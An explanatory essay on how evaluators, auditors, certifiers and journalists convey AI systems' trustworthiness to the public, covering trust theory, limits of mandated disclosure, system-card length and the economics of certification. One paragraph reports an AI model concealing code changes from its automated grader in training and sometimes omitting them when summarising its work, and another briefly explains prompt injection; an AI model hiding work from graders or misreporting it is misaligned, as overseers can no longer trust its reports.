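# How Third-Party Evaluators and Other Intermediaries Convey the Trustworthiness of AI Systems to the Public

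## What it means to convey the trustworthiness of an AI system

Conveying the trustworthiness of an AI system means getting evidence about it to the people who must decide how far to rely on it, in a form they can use, without making the system look better or worse than it is. These people include those who use the system, for example to answer medical questions or write software, and those affected by decisions that others make with its help, such as job applicants. Most of them cannot test the system or understand the tests that specialists run, so they depend on intermediaries. An intermediary is any person or organization that stands between the technical evidence and these people, such as a laboratory that tests a model for dangerous abilities, a consumer magazine that compares chatbots, or a reporter who explains a safety report.

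Surveys from the autumn of 2026 suggest that Americans want outside checks of this kind. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 US adults, 64 percent said AI is developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent reported little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 percent would require those companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Supporting a standard in a poll is easier than looking up a rating and acting on it, so these results don't show how many people would use independent evaluations.

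### Trust and trustworthiness

The 74 percent figure measures an attitude, not whether the leaders of AI companies deserve more trust than they get. In *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) argued that public debate keeps confusing how much people trust with how much trust is deserved. She rejected the common claims that trust has declined, that society should have more of it and that someone should rebuild it. The aim should be to trust only the trustworthy, rather than to trust more, since the clients who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. Nor can a company rebuild trust, because other people give it. A company can only behave in a trustworthy way and supply evidence that people can use to judge whether it does.

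That judgement is always about competence, honesty and reliability in a particular task. O'Neill would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach small children to read but not to drive the school minibus. O'Neill therefore sees little value in polls about trust, since a person asked "Do you trust fishmongers?" would sensibly reply "To do what?" The same objection applies to the Quinnipiac result, which does not show whether respondents would let a chatbot translate a menu or check a tax return. Trustworthiness, then, is the set of qualities in a system and its maker that justify relying on the system for a given purpose, whether or not people do.

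O'Neill (2002) argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from a series of BBC lectures, that openness can produce a flood of unsorted information, some of it false, and does little for trust unless people already trust those who sort and assess the material. O'Neill was talking about hospitals, schools and universities, but the argument also explains why publishing everything tends not to be enough for AI developers, and why intermediaries matter. The intermediary then needs to be trustworthy too, and O'Neill did not think this regress has a complete solution. It helps to be able to trace a specific claim to a particular source and run some checks on that source.

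In the same lectures, O'Neill warned that performance indicators are often chosen because they are easy to measure, and that institutions then focus on improving their scores. A hospital can shorten its waiting list by favouring quick procedures, even if other patients need treatment more. O'Neill preferred informed, independent judgement from people with the time and experience to assess the evidence. Such judgements are harder to compare across institutions than league table rankings, which may be one reason league tables remain in use.

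### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust is reliance in proportion to actual trustworthiness. Suppose a chatbot is good at suggesting dinners from whatever is in the fridge but poor at judging whether two medicines are safe together. A person with calibrated trust follows its dinner suggestions but asks a pharmacist about the medicines. Someone who acts on both answers trusts the chatbot too much, while someone who rejects both needlessly gives up useful help with dinner.

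*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) divides appropriate trust into calibration, specificity and resolution, following a 2004 paper by Lee and See on trust in automation. "Calibration" here means only that a person's level of trust matches the system's trustworthiness. "Specificity" is the ability to tell the system's functions apart, for example by trusting a chatbot on recipes but not on medicines. "Resolution" is how much trust changes when the system changes. If an update makes the chatbot dependable on medicines, the user's reliance should grow, and if a later update makes it worse, reliance should shrink. This adjustment is difficult because people may not know that an update has happened.

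Where O'Neill puts trustworthiness ahead of trust, Liao and Sundar criticise the AI field for focusing on trustworthiness and neglecting how people form their judgements. Users judge a model's trustworthiness from cues such as the interface, the documentation, a confident tone and other people's ratings, because they never observe it directly. Many users apply rules of thumb to these cues, especially when they lack the time or knowledge to consider them more carefully. In a survey cited by Liao and Sundar, which asked 2,500 people how they judged websites, participants mentioned the look of the design more often than any other cue. Even technically sound explanations of an AI system's output can lead people to rely on it too heavily.

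The two positions are compatible, and an intermediary has to satisfy both. A published grade is one more cue, and it can mislead readers even when the assessment behind it is accurate, for instance if testers examined only the recipes and readers assume the grade also covers the medicines.

### The system and the company behind it

A user who relies on an AI assistant also relies on the company that built it. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, treat these as two separate targets of trust and ask about competence and alignment in each case. Competence is the ability to do what users expect. Alignment here means a fit with the user's own values and interests. (All six authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind, which build such assistants.)

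Their holiday example shows why the separation matters. A user thinks of an assistant as a friend who books trips to suit the user's tastes, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for privileged access. The assistant may be very good at booking, and it does what its developer intended, but the developer's interests conflict with the user's. A test of booking skill would probably miss this conflict. To find it, someone would have to read the company's contracts or compare many bookings with the alternatives available at the time. Misalignment can also arise by accident, as when developers train a medical assistant on an internet forum where laypeople swap advice, and it then gives persuasive but unsafe recommendations.

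Some philosophers regard trusting a machine as a category error, because trust involves beliefs about motives and commitments, which an AI system lacks. On their view, people can rely on the system but cannot trust it. Manzini and colleagues answer that people may trust a system in a derived sense, by trusting those who designed or checked it. They add that even reliance presupposes regular, predictable behaviour, which AI systems often fail to show. The distinction matters little for an intermediary, because users need to know whether their reliance is justified in either case.

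Manzini and colleagues draw a more useful distinction in practice, between trust and confidence. A patient who knows nothing about a particular doctor can still have confidence in the hospital, because licences, professional norms and laws govern what happens there. For AI assistants, they want evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's practices, and governance by third parties such as regulators, standards bodies, auditors and civil society groups, whom they call "custodians of public trust". They doubt that a developer's own practices are enough, given its competing commercial aims, and they describe all such evidence as a signal of trustworthiness, not proof. They also note that one company may train a model while another builds the product on it. A favourable verdict on the model therefore does not automatically apply to the product.

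### From a test to a decision

Between a technical result and a decision there are usually several hands. The same organisation sometimes does more than one of these jobs.

| Step | What happens | Who typically does it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Someone runs the system on chosen tasks, or inspects the company's processes | Developers' own staff, third-party evaluators, public institutes, academics |
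| Interpretation | Someone decides what the result implies outside the test | Evaluators, auditors, public institutes |
| Verdict | An organisation publishes a finding, grade or certificate | Auditors, certifiers, consumer organisations, research nonprofits |
| Guidance | Someone tells a particular audience what the verdict means for them | Consumer organisations, think tanks, public institutes, journalists |
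| Action | A person or institution uses, buys, avoids, repairs or regulates the system | Users, parents, employers, hospitals, lawmakers, developers |

A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI system or examines the company behind it, and is separate from both the developer and the deployer (the business that puts the system to use). Public institutes are government bodies with technical staff. Think tanks mostly write for officials and legislators, while consumer organisations and journalists write for the general public.

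A New York City law on hiring software illustrates these steps. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report from the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, describes Local Law 144, which requires providers of automated hiring tools to commission an independent measurement of each tool's "impact ratio". This is the selection rate for one demographic group divided by the rate for the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool passes 30 percent of applicants from one group and 40 percent from the most selected group, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Somebody then has to interpret that number. Employment testing in the United States commonly uses a threshold of 0.8, and this tool would fall below it. But Bogen cautions that such thresholds may not be meaningful, and with few applicants the shortfall could be due to chance. Whoever publishes the conclusion has to decide how much of that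 doubt to include. A journalist or an advice group may then explain it to job seekers, and the employer decides whether to keep the tool.

The vocabulary for all this is loose. Bogen observes that people often use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and "assurance" interchangeably, and that the confusion leaves them expecting different things from the same exercise. Five of the terms are worth keeping apart:

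- An evaluation is a test of what a model or system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Computing the ratio of 0.75 is an evaluation.
- An audit is a check of a company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, usually with access to non-public information. An auditor of the hiring tool might ask whether the vendor measured the right applicants and kept proper records.
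- Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a published standard.
- A label is a short public mark, such as a seal or a grade, that stands for a longer assessment.
- A scorecard is a comparative grading of several companies or products on a common set of indicators.

In practice, people blur these distinctions, and many call the New York measurement a "bias audit". Bogen advises asking what an exercise is for, which may be to inform people about a system's characteristics and risks, evaluate whether safeguards are adequate, communicate with those affected, or change somebody's behaviour. A test that helps an engineer find a fault may not help a parent choose a homework app.

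### Degrees of independence

Assessments labeled "third party" can differ in how independent they are. Bogen proposes rating an assessment's independence as low, medium or high based on who chooses which systems to examine, who sets the questions, who controls publication, and whether the assessor hopes for a lasting relationship with the company.

The evaluators at the low end are mostly a company's own staff. They know the system, can examine it before launch and can test fixes directly. But they can also choose the methods most likely to make it look good and withhold bad results. An outside organisation may be near this end too. Bogen's example is METR, a research nonprofit that has worked with leading developers on tests of their models and has itself warned against treating that work as meaningful oversight.

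Medium independence covers outside reviewers who have no strong stake in the result but have a contract with the company. Two audits of hiring software show how much these arrangements vary. HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA and required a legal agreement to access the report, which did not disclose how much influence HireVue had over the wording. A rival, pymetrics, worked with academic researchers who made the contract, audit protocol and budget public. It paid their university through a research grant before they delivered any results, and it gave up the right to edit or suppress the findings, except to protect proprietary information. In O'Neill's terms, pymetrics made itself vulnerable to the people checking it, which O'Neill considers very good evidence of trustworthiness. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement for an apparent conflict of interest.

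Journalists, academics, research institutions and advocacy groups have done most of the highly independent assessments, sometimes without the company's knowledge. They can ask what they like and publish what they find. Bogen expects the public to trust their conclusions most, which is a plausible prediction rather than a measured result. But these assessors can usually examine only the public version of a product, after its release, when it may already have done harm. A system can also pass every statistical test for bias that outsiders can run and still rely on stereotypes that only an inspection of its inner workings would reveal. Because the most independent assessors often have the least access, readers who judge reports by independence alone will sometimes trust the wrong one.

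Legal compulsion can ease this conflict. The US Department of Justice's settlement with Meta over discriminatory housing advertisements required the company to hire an outside reviewer to verify its compliance with agreed metrics. Meta could propose the reviewer, but the government could object and ask the court to choose another. The settlement also listed the information Meta had to hand over, and either side could take disputes to the court.

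## Why individual consumers cannot evaluate AI systems themselves

An ordinary user of an AI system can rely only on the product itself and whatever the developer chooses to publish about it, with no settlement like Meta's to draw on. That is enough to judge a dinner suggestion, which anyone can test by cooking it, but not to establish whether a chatbot gives safe advice about medicines or whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly.

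### What users cannot see

Wrong answers from a language model usually read as smoothly as right ones. People tend to ask about things they do not know, so they have little to check the reply against. The same problem arises when a model reports on its own work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a test of this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on its Transparency Hub, a website with plain-language summaries of test results. In some training exercises, Claude had concealed code changes from the automated system that graded its work. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 records of those sessions and asked it to summarise the work, without asking about the changes. The summaries mentioned them 96.2 percent of the time. About one in 26 left them out, and someone who read only one of those would have had no reason to look further.

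Other faults are too rare for most users to encounter. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 answers. Someone who asks it ten questions a day gets 3,650 answers in a year and has about a 69 percent chance (0.9999^3,650) of receiving no dangerous advice. Most such users will truthfully report after a year that they have not had this problem. But if a million people use the chatbot this much, it gives dangerous advice about 1,000 times a day.

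Unfair treatment is harder to notice, because it only shows up when someone compares results for many people. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool sees only their own result, and calculating the impact ratio in the New York example requires the selection rates for every group. Some harms also appear long after the advice that caused them. A person who follows a chatbot's poor pension advice may not find out for twenty years. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it, and much of what AI systems do fits that description.

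Developers also withhold information that users cannot discover by using a system. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of two 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as undisclosed. Few users could make use of details about a model's architecture. Training data matters more to them than they might expect, because a model that was trained on the test questions can score well from memory, and an outsider cannot tell this from real ability.

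*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about this kind of contamination. It also found that a background safeguard made the model worse at some advanced tasks, with no explicit notice to users. Affected users would have seen only a weaker answer, which looks the same as an ordinary failure. Simula found similar limits in the documents it reviewed from OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more about contamination than those companies did.

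The gaps are wider among smaller developers. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. More than 90 percent covered architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics, but over 80 percent did not cover interpretability, or how well people can explain a model's outputs. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) reports that most system cards, longer documents that developers publish with major models, describe the model but omit the rest of the product, such as access controls and how long the company keeps its logs.

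Even published results take training to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. To use this result, a reader has to know that in prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, so that the model will follow them. The reader must also judge whether the benchmark's attacks resemble real ones and whether the best result so far is good enough to let the model handle their inbox.

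A sound judgement of an AI system can quickly go out of date. Anthropic dated the Fable 5 card 9 June 2026, and by 11 June it had changed how one of the model's safeguards behaved (probably the hidden one that Simula described). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a plain-text copy of the revised card, when a request triggers certain safeguards, the app now passes it to an Opus model, from another line of Claude models, and tells the user which model answered. This is more open, but someone who thinks they are assessing Fable 5 may partly be assessing Opus. Consumers would also have to repeat the assessment for every other AI system that affects them, including those they never notice, such as a bank's fraud filter.

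### People who never chose to use AI

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that the public cannot evaluate AI systems and should not have to. (Knowles worked at Lancaster University and Richards at IBM, which sells AI systems.) The paper observes that research on trust in AI had mostly assumed a user deciding whether to rely on one identifiable system. Most people encounter AI as part of something else, often without knowing it, and are "subject to AI" whether they want it or not. Their distrust therefore puts little pressure on the market, because someone who distrusts the model behind a credit decision cannot take their business away from its maker.

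The usual model of trust comes from studies of people who work together. A person judges whether a colleague is able, well-intentioned and principled, decides whether to accept the risk of relying on them, and then acts. The outcome strengthens or weakens the original judgment. Knowles and Richards accept for the sake of argument that individuals come to trust AI systems this way, then show that each stage breaks down for the public.

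The first obstacle is forming a sound belief about whether an AI system is trustworthy. To do this, a person would have to assess several stages of the model's development and keep monitoring its behaviour afterwards. The public lacks the expertise and capacity to do so for even one system, let alone all of them. People also cannot learn from a system's behaviour if they do not know they have encountered it.

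The decision stage assumes that people understand the risks they are accepting, but the same lack of expertise prevents them from doing so. Knowles and Richards also consider "risk" too narrow a word. Someone who relies on a colleague to finish a task is weighing a possible loss, but a calculation of personal risk does not answer whether AI is good for society.

Members of the public are rarely free to act on their judgement of an AI system. A person may distrust a system that their employer has adopted and still have to behave as if they trusted it. Knowles and Richards point out that this also removes a form of discipline found in ordinary relationships, where people can withdraw from or penalise someone who lets them down, which gives that person a reason to behave better.

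Knowles and Richards draw their alternative from sociology. People in modern societies depend on far more strangers than they could assess, so they trust laws and sanctions to keep those strangers in line. Knowles and Richards want the public to be able to trust "AI-as-an-institution" in the same way, by which they mean the wider system that sets rules for AI companies and has the resources to enforce them.

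In one account, which draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, a system that supports public trust has three parts. People need signs they can recognise, such as a doctor's white coat. They need to know the rules and see that breaking them has consequences. And somebody needs the power to enforce the rules, with checks on that power, so that the public does not have to rely on the goodwill of a few individuals. Failure in one part damages the rest. If nobody punishes companies that break the rules, for instance, the rules lose their authority.

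Knowles and Richards argue that AI documentation should be designed mainly for expert auditors who have the authority to act on what they find. Other researchers have compared this documentation to the nutrition label on food, but Knowles and Richards doubt that members of the public could use it to make informed decisions. They also propose a body of decided cases, similar to case law, to help regulators judge similar systems consistently.

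Regulators and companies would tell the public when they had found and discontinued a harmful system, and a company with a certificate would explain how rigorous the certification was. Knowles and Richards expect large numbers of self-awarded certificates to damage trust. They expect public explanations of how a model works to damage it too, because these imply that people have to understand AI to be safe from it. Individuals could still challenge a system in court, and their lawsuits would add to the body of cases.

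The three-stage account is convincing for AI that people do not choose, but weaker for chatbots, which many people have since chosen to use and could give up. Knowles and Richards also ran no survey or experiment to test their alternative explanation, which is that people distrust AI because they see no system guaranteeing its trustworthiness, and that failure to understand the technology has little to do with it. In the Quinnipiac poll, a large majority supported independent safety standards, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

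Enforcement may also be visible without being effective. A regulator that publicised a few small cases could win public trust while missing the large ones, so somebody would still have to check the regulator. O'Neill thought this regress had no complete solution.

### What happens when people get more information

Lawmakers have often tried the cheaper remedy of giving individuals the facts and letting them decide. Website privacy policies are a good test of this approach. In the early years of online shopping, the US Federal Trade Commission encouraged companies to publish such policies voluntarily. Visitors were supposed to read them and favour the sites with better protections, which would push other sites to improve theirs.

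McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), worked out how long this would take. They collected the policies of 75 popular websites, which ranged from 144 to 7,669 words with a median of 2,514. At 250 words a minute, a policy of median length takes about ten minutes. They estimated that the average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each policy once would take 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day. That was more than half the time people then spent online. (The paper's closing discussion gives 201 hours, which does not match its own calculation.)

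Skimming privacy policies instead of reading them in full would only cut the estimated time from 244 hours a year to 154. McDonald and Cranor based the skimming estimate on a study in which they asked 212 people to answer questions about a policy and discarded 44 of the results as outliers. Participants took around six minutes to find the company's street address. The number of sites is the least certain part of the estimate, because the researchers had to extrapolate from weekly and monthly figures, but halving it would still leave 122 hours of full reading. Tkacik reported in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* (2017) that even Cranor, who studies privacy policies for a living, does not spend 244 hours a year on them.

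In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argued much more broadly that laws requiring one party to give another standard information, for example about a loan or a medical treatment, usually do not work. They found several hundred such laws in California, Michigan and Illinois, and based their conclusion on a review of published research. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a later blog post about the book that grew out of this work, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

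Ben-Shahar and Schneider attribute part of the problem to poor comprehension. In one study they cite, women of above-average literacy answered three simple questions about probability and percentages. Thirty percent got all three wrong, and only 16 percent got all three right. Simpler wording has limits too, because technical terms stand for complicated ideas that take many more words to explain. One carefully simplified guide for prostate cancer patients still required a seventh-grade reading level, which they say would exclude roughly half the population.

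They give most weight to what they call the accumulation problem, which is that a single disclosure may be worth reading but people receive far too many. They invent Chris Consumer, who conscientiously reads everything. He reads the warning on the toaster cord, 3,350 words of terms before the sports scores, and a two-page form before a flu shot, then falls asleep over the papers for refinancing his house. Each document might have helped if Chris had only one decision to make, but together they take time from the decisions he cares about.

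Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think disclosure can do harm. Lawmakers who have required it may consider the problem solved and never try a better remedy. A company that has disclosed an oppressive contract term in the approved way may also find the term easier to defend in court.

In *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review, Wharton professor Eric Orts replied that Ben-Shahar and Schneider had overstated their case against disclosure. He accepts many of their examples, including consumer loans, but points to apparent successes such as the Energy Star label for efficient appliances and fuel economy figures for cars. Disclosure can also work without careful readers, because a firm that has to report on itself may examine its own conduct and improve it. Some of the unread text that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ridicule, such as Apple's iTunes terms, is there to protect the company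 legally, and no regulator required it.

The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider make an exception for the hygiene grades that restaurants in Los Angeles County display in their windows. Anyone can understand a grade, it seems to have influenced customers, and restaurants became cleaner. The evidence is therefore strongest against long, technical documents that individuals are supposed to analyse themselves. System cards for AI models are such documents if the intended reader is a consumer, though specialists may still learn a lot from them.

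### How long it takes to read about a model

System cards have grown quickly. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 ran to 120 pages, nearly three times as long as the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Willison (2025), in *System Card*. Just over a year later the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached 319 pages. Its text contains about 517,000 characters, or roughly 80,000 words, which is the length of a novel. At 240 words a minute:

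80,000 words / 240 words per minute = 333 minutes, or about 5.5 hours

A user who wants to keep up has to read more than one card. In 2026 Anthropic published cards for at least eight releases that were open to the general public: Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2. If all eight were as long as the Fable 5 card, reading them would take about 44 hours, more than a normal working week. But some are shorter. The LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* puts the September card at a little over 200 pages, and if every card except Fable 5's were about that length, the total would fall to 30 hours. Someone who uses only one line of models could skip several cards, while anyone comparing Claude with products from OpenAI and Google would have more to read.

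These figures are for reading at an ordinary pace, without stopping to look up terms or check claims. Even the reviewer in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, also on LessWrong, who had covered several earlier cards, decided to skip parts of this one.

Consumers can read a card's executive summary in three or four minutes, but the summary can contain errors. In the original Fable 5 card, the summary rated the model's alignment risk (roughly, the danger of serious harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low", while the main text rated it "very low". Anyone who read only the summary got the wrong rating until Anthropic corrected it on 25 June, 16 days after publication.

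Researchers have tried to design documents that suit ordinary readers better. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents the same test records as a plain-language summary by default and as a detailed version for researchers. In the summary, the detailed version's list of missing test settings becomes a statement that nobody documented how the model was prompted. People interviewed for the project were generally positive about it, and one liked that it saved time.

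*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) reports a study of 235 people: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 ordinary individuals. They used a short card and a report on the risks and benefits of an AI use to decide whether to recommend or reject the system. Participants preferred the card because they found it clear and quick to understand, though some thought it too simple for complex decisions.

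Both results are about what readers liked, which is weaker evidence than what they understood, because people can like a clear page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A stricter study would give ordinary users a mix of sound and faulty AI answers, with and without the card, and count how many faults they caught.

### Whether better-equipped users could manage

The most common proposal for helping individuals is to teach AI literacy. People can learn that a confident tone is not evidence of accuracy, that a chatbot may give good answers about recipes and bad ones about medicines, and that they should open the sources it cites. Knowing this would bring many people closer to calibrated trust in the tools they use every day. But a course cannot reveal a company's training data, and part of what it teaches about particular products will be out of date within months.

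A little teaching about AI could make people more confident without making them better judges of it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study in which doctors tried to educate patients about end-of-life care, and the patients came away with strong preferences about treatments they did not understand. Expertise does not remove the difficulty either. Elizabeth Warren, who taught contract law at Harvard, admitted that she could not understand half of a credit card contract.

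People can judge an AI system well from personal experience when its mistakes are common, quick to appear and easy to recognise. Ben-Shahar and Schneider acknowledge that people become expert at decisions they make regularly. A programmer who uses a coding assistant all day learns which jobs it tends to get wrong, though an update may make that knowledge out of date. The programmer learns almost nothing about how the assistant would behave in a rare emergency, and a job applicant who never sees the hiring tool cannot learn about it from experience at all.

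User reviews can alert people to faults they would probably never meet themselves, such as a problem that affects one user in a thousand. Ben-Shahar and Schneider approve of such ratings, citing eBay buyers who pay strangers in advance because earlier customers were satisfied. But an eBay buyer knows whether the parcel arrived, while someone who receives a fluent but wrong answer about tax may give it five stars without noticing the error. Reviews are therefore a reasonable guide to speed, price and convenience, but a poor one to accuracy or fairness. They may also describe a version of the product that no longer exists.

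Liao and Sundar describe focus groups with 109 people, which showed that users routinely treat good ratings and a familiar name as signs that a website is trustworthy. A high score can therefore increase trust in qualities that the reviewers could not judge.

AI assistants could do the reading for consumers. An assistant can go through a 319-page card in seconds, explain prompt injection in plain words and pick out the passages that matter to a parent or a small business. It could also have found that the risk grades in the Fable 5 card's summary differed from those in the main text. Assistants therefore largely remove the problem of reading time and help people who would struggle with the original.

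An AI assistant that relies on a developer's own account of a system does not supply anything the developer left out, and it will tend to repeat the developer's emphasis. The LessWrong review of Fable 5.1 suggests that confused readers ask an AI model, and it names Fable as one option. Asking Fable creates a conflict of interest, because the user is relying on a product to explain the evidence about itself. An assistant from another company is a better choice, but it can still make mistakes that sound plausible, so the user should ask for page references and check at least the important ones.

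An earlier attempt to automate this kind of reading had little effect. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was a standard that let websites publish their privacy policies in a form that software could read, so that a browser could tell users whether a site's policy was acceptable to them. McDonald and Cranor note that popular browsers supported P3P but that most users remained unfamiliar with it. AI assistants have an advantage over P3P because they can read ordinary prose and many people already use them. But someone who does not know that an AI system is involved in a decision will not think to ask about it.

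### Who bears the burden

All of these remedies work best for people who already have time, education and confidence. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandated disclosure helps these people most, although they need it least. They cite research in which people with more income and education understood credit better, and a study in which disclosures about used cars did not help poor buyers. Well-informed customers may even gain at the expense of others. The cable company Comcast let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration if they notified it within 30 days. Only sophisticated customers were likely to do so, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that all customers paid, through their bills, for the lawsuits that those who opted out could then bring.

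The same pattern is likely with AI, where people with little time or money are less able to evaluate systems and more exposed to their mistakes. Some people would spend forty hours reading about AI as a hobby, but a parent with two jobs doesn't have the time. Liao and Sundar report that newcomers to AI and people working under mental strain are more likely to over-rely on it. People who cannot afford a lawyer or an accountant have more reason to ask a chatbot, and are less likely to have a professional catch its mistakes. Someone who needs a job quickly cannot realistically avoid employers that use hiring software.

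Simple public grades could reduce this inequality, because they take little effort to understand and can change what companies do. When a restaurant cleans its kitchen to earn a better hygiene grade, customers who never looked at the grade benefit too. However, Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite research which found that hospital report cards helped healthier patients and left sicker ones worse off.

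## How an outside verdict works in a market where buyers cannot judge quality

Restaurant grades and hospital report cards are outside verdicts, in which someone other than the seller judges quality and publishes the result. Economists have studied such verdicts for decades in markets for food, surgery, cars and bonds. Their work helps predict when a verdict on an AI system will be useful to people who cannot judge it themselves, and when it could make matters worse.

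### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify products by when buyers can judge their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can judge by inspecting it before they pay. Wine is an experience good, because buyers have to drink it to judge it. Phillip Nelson described these two types in 1970. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which buyers cannot judge even after using them.

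An AI assistant has qualities of all three types. Anyone can check the price before subscribing, and users can tell within a week whether the assistant is quick and pleasant to work with. But they may never learn whether it was right about two medicines, or what the company does with the conversation.

The problem is worse when the seller also decides what the customer needs. A car owner whose engine runs again after a repair doesn't know whether a cheaper repair would have worked. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how an expert can exploit this by doing too little, doing more than necessary, or charging for work that nobody did. It cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Customers of an AI agent that bills for the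 computing it uses, and decides how much a task requires, are in a similar position to the car owner.

Economists disagree about whether competition prevents this kind of cheating. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, honest pricing can emerge under several conditions, one of which is that customers can either verify what work the expert did or hold the expert liable if the problem remains. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) instead models customers who cannot assess the service they need before or after buying it, and finds that some fraud always persists. Someone who asks a chatbot for tax advice is usually more like the customers in the second model.

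### How bad products drive out good ones

Hidden quality can ruin a market even without outright fraud. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the standard account; "lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

Suppose a market has 200 products, half of them good and half bad. A good product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs the seller 80. A bad one is worth 40 and costs 30. Buyers know these figures but cannot tell which product is which, so the most they will pay is the average value:

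0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70

The sellers of good products cannot cover their costs at 70, so they leave. Buyers realise that only bad products remain and will pay no more than 40. Nobody buys a good product, although each one is worth 20 more to buyers than it costs to make. The sellers of good products will return only if buyers are willing to pay at least 80, which requires buyers to believe that at least two thirds of the products on offer are good.

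With more grades of quality, the whole market can disappear. In Akerlof's version, the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value a car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. At a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell, so the average car on sale has a quality of p/2. Buyers will pay 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p for it, which is below the asking price whatever that price is, so no cars are sold. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business that never takes place as well as the money that cheated customers lose.

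The market for AI systems has not collapsed like this, partly because users can judge some of a system's qualities. The economic model applies better to the qualities they cannot see. A developer that spends heavily on reducing rare but dangerous answers will struggle to charge more if customers can't tell the difference. Much of the benefit goes to the reputation of AI products in general, which the developer's less careful competitors share.

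Akerlof lists several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. Guarantees and brands work less well for credence goods, because customers have to notice a failure before they can claim a refund or take their business elsewhere. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economic research, Dranove and Jin (2010) observe that this is why warranties are uncommon for professional services.

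### What a certifier adds

Now suppose that a certifier tests all 200 products without charging anyone. Its test is imperfect and passes 90 percent of the good products and 20 percent of the bad ones. That makes 90 good products and 20 bad ones with a pass, so the chance that a certified product is good is 90/110, or about 82 percent. Its value to a buyer is therefore:

0.82 × 100 + 0.18 × 40 ≈ 89

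This is more than 80, so sellers of good products that passed can return. The ten good products that failed stay off the market because buyers assume anything without a pass is bad. The table adds up the gains from trade, which are what each product sold is worth to its buyer minus what it cost to make.

| Situation | Good products sold | Bad products sold | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certifier | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
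| Imperfect certifier | 90 | 100 | 2,800 |
| Buyers can see quality | 100 | 100 | 3,000 |

The imperfect test recovers most of what the market had lost. How many bad products could it pass before it stopped working? If b is the percentage of bad products that pass, good sellers return only if at least two thirds of the certified products are good:

90 / (90 + b) ≥ 2/3, which gives b ≤ 45

Good sellers gain from returning only if the certifier passes fewer than 45 percent of bad products. At 45 percent, a product that passes is worth 80 on average, and good sellers only break even. A pass makes a product more likely to be good, but buyers who treat it as a guarantee trust it too much. Even with the stricter test, 18 percent of buyers who pay 89 get a product worth 40.

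What a pass means also depends on the share of products on the market that are good. If only 30 percent were good, products certified by the same test would be worth 79.5 on average, and good sellers would stay away. Buyers therefore cannot tell from a certifier's published error rates alone how likely a certified product is to be good.

Certification can even do harm. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show in a theoretical paper that a costly or very inaccurate certifier can leave a market worse off, because products without a certificate look worse than they did before. The effect is easy to reproduce here. If 70 percent of products were good, the average would be worth 82 and every product would sell with no certifier at all. Introduce the test, and the tenth of good products that fail it become unsellable, with nothing gained in return. (This leaves out any improvement that sellers make in order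 to pass, which may be the main benefit.)

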